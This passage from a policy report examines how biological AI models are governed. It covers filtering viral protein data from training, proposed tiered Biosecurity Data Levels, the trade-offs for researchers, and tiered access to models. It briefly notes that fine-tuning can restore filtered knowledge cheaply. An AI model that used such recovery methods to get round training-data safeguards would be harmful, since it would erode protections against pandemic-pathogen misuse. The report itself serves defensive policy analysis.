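Deciding what to exclude is much easier for a protein database than for the web, because each entry records which organism the protein comes from. The researchers could therefore filter mostly by label, though they had to correct a few cases by hand, such as nine entries on official control lists that their software couldn't match. They had no errors like the *Deep Ignorance* filter's removal of an article about basketball.

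Protein models also seem less able to recover information that filtering removed. In models with 650 million parameters, filtering mainly affected the virus families that the researchers had removed, and learning from other families did not make up the loss. Wei and colleagues' results on distant relatives suggest the same.

However, anyone can download labelled viral sequences from public databases. The labels that make a protein filter precise also make the removed proteins easy to find, whereas the attack on the text models relied on an expensive collection of papers. Computing is cheap for both kinds of model, since the October study estimates that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs would cost about $50.

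### Proposals to restrict new data

If a developer's exclusion fails because the data is available elsewhere, governments could restrict the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Type of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
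| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

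At the framework's top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing system and take away only results that had passed a check. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* gives an estimate that the restrictions would affect 1% of data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework.

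The rules would apply only to newly created data because, as Axios notes, nobody can recall data already on the open web. They would therefore not have prevented any of the fine-tuning experiments above, which used public sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues worry more about laboratory measurements of what particular mutations do, which take money and expertise to produce. They assume a model needs such measurements to learn the most dangerous traits, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, they would have to revise the framework.

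The October study gives the proposal some support. Filtering mostly affected the families removed, so restricting data on a few dangerous families might do little harm to research on the rest.

But some scientists need the data that the upper levels would restrict. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a project that adapted ESM-2 to study new coronavirus variants, using data on how fast earlier variants had spread and how well mutations evaded antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help during the outbreak, but researchers also need the data beforehand to build and test their models.

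Researchers have reason to worry about delays, given their experience with other controls. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health committees that screen requests for human genetic data can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared one for small laboratories. They also accept that the rules can't work in the long run unless every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar ones.

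Restricting data can also make models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a model is trained on proprietary or state-controlled data, outsiders can't easily evaluate what it might be able to do.

Supporters argue that controlled access could make more data available, and EBRC (2026) makes this case for biological data held by US agencies. Records that are harmless individually may together reveal a pathogen's characteristics, so agencies could share combined datasets more safely with tiered controls.

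Governments and developers could also control access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from the biosecurity programme NTI|bio that would set access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. For the riskiest models, a developer might have to vet users and keep the weights private, and it could then also use classifiers.
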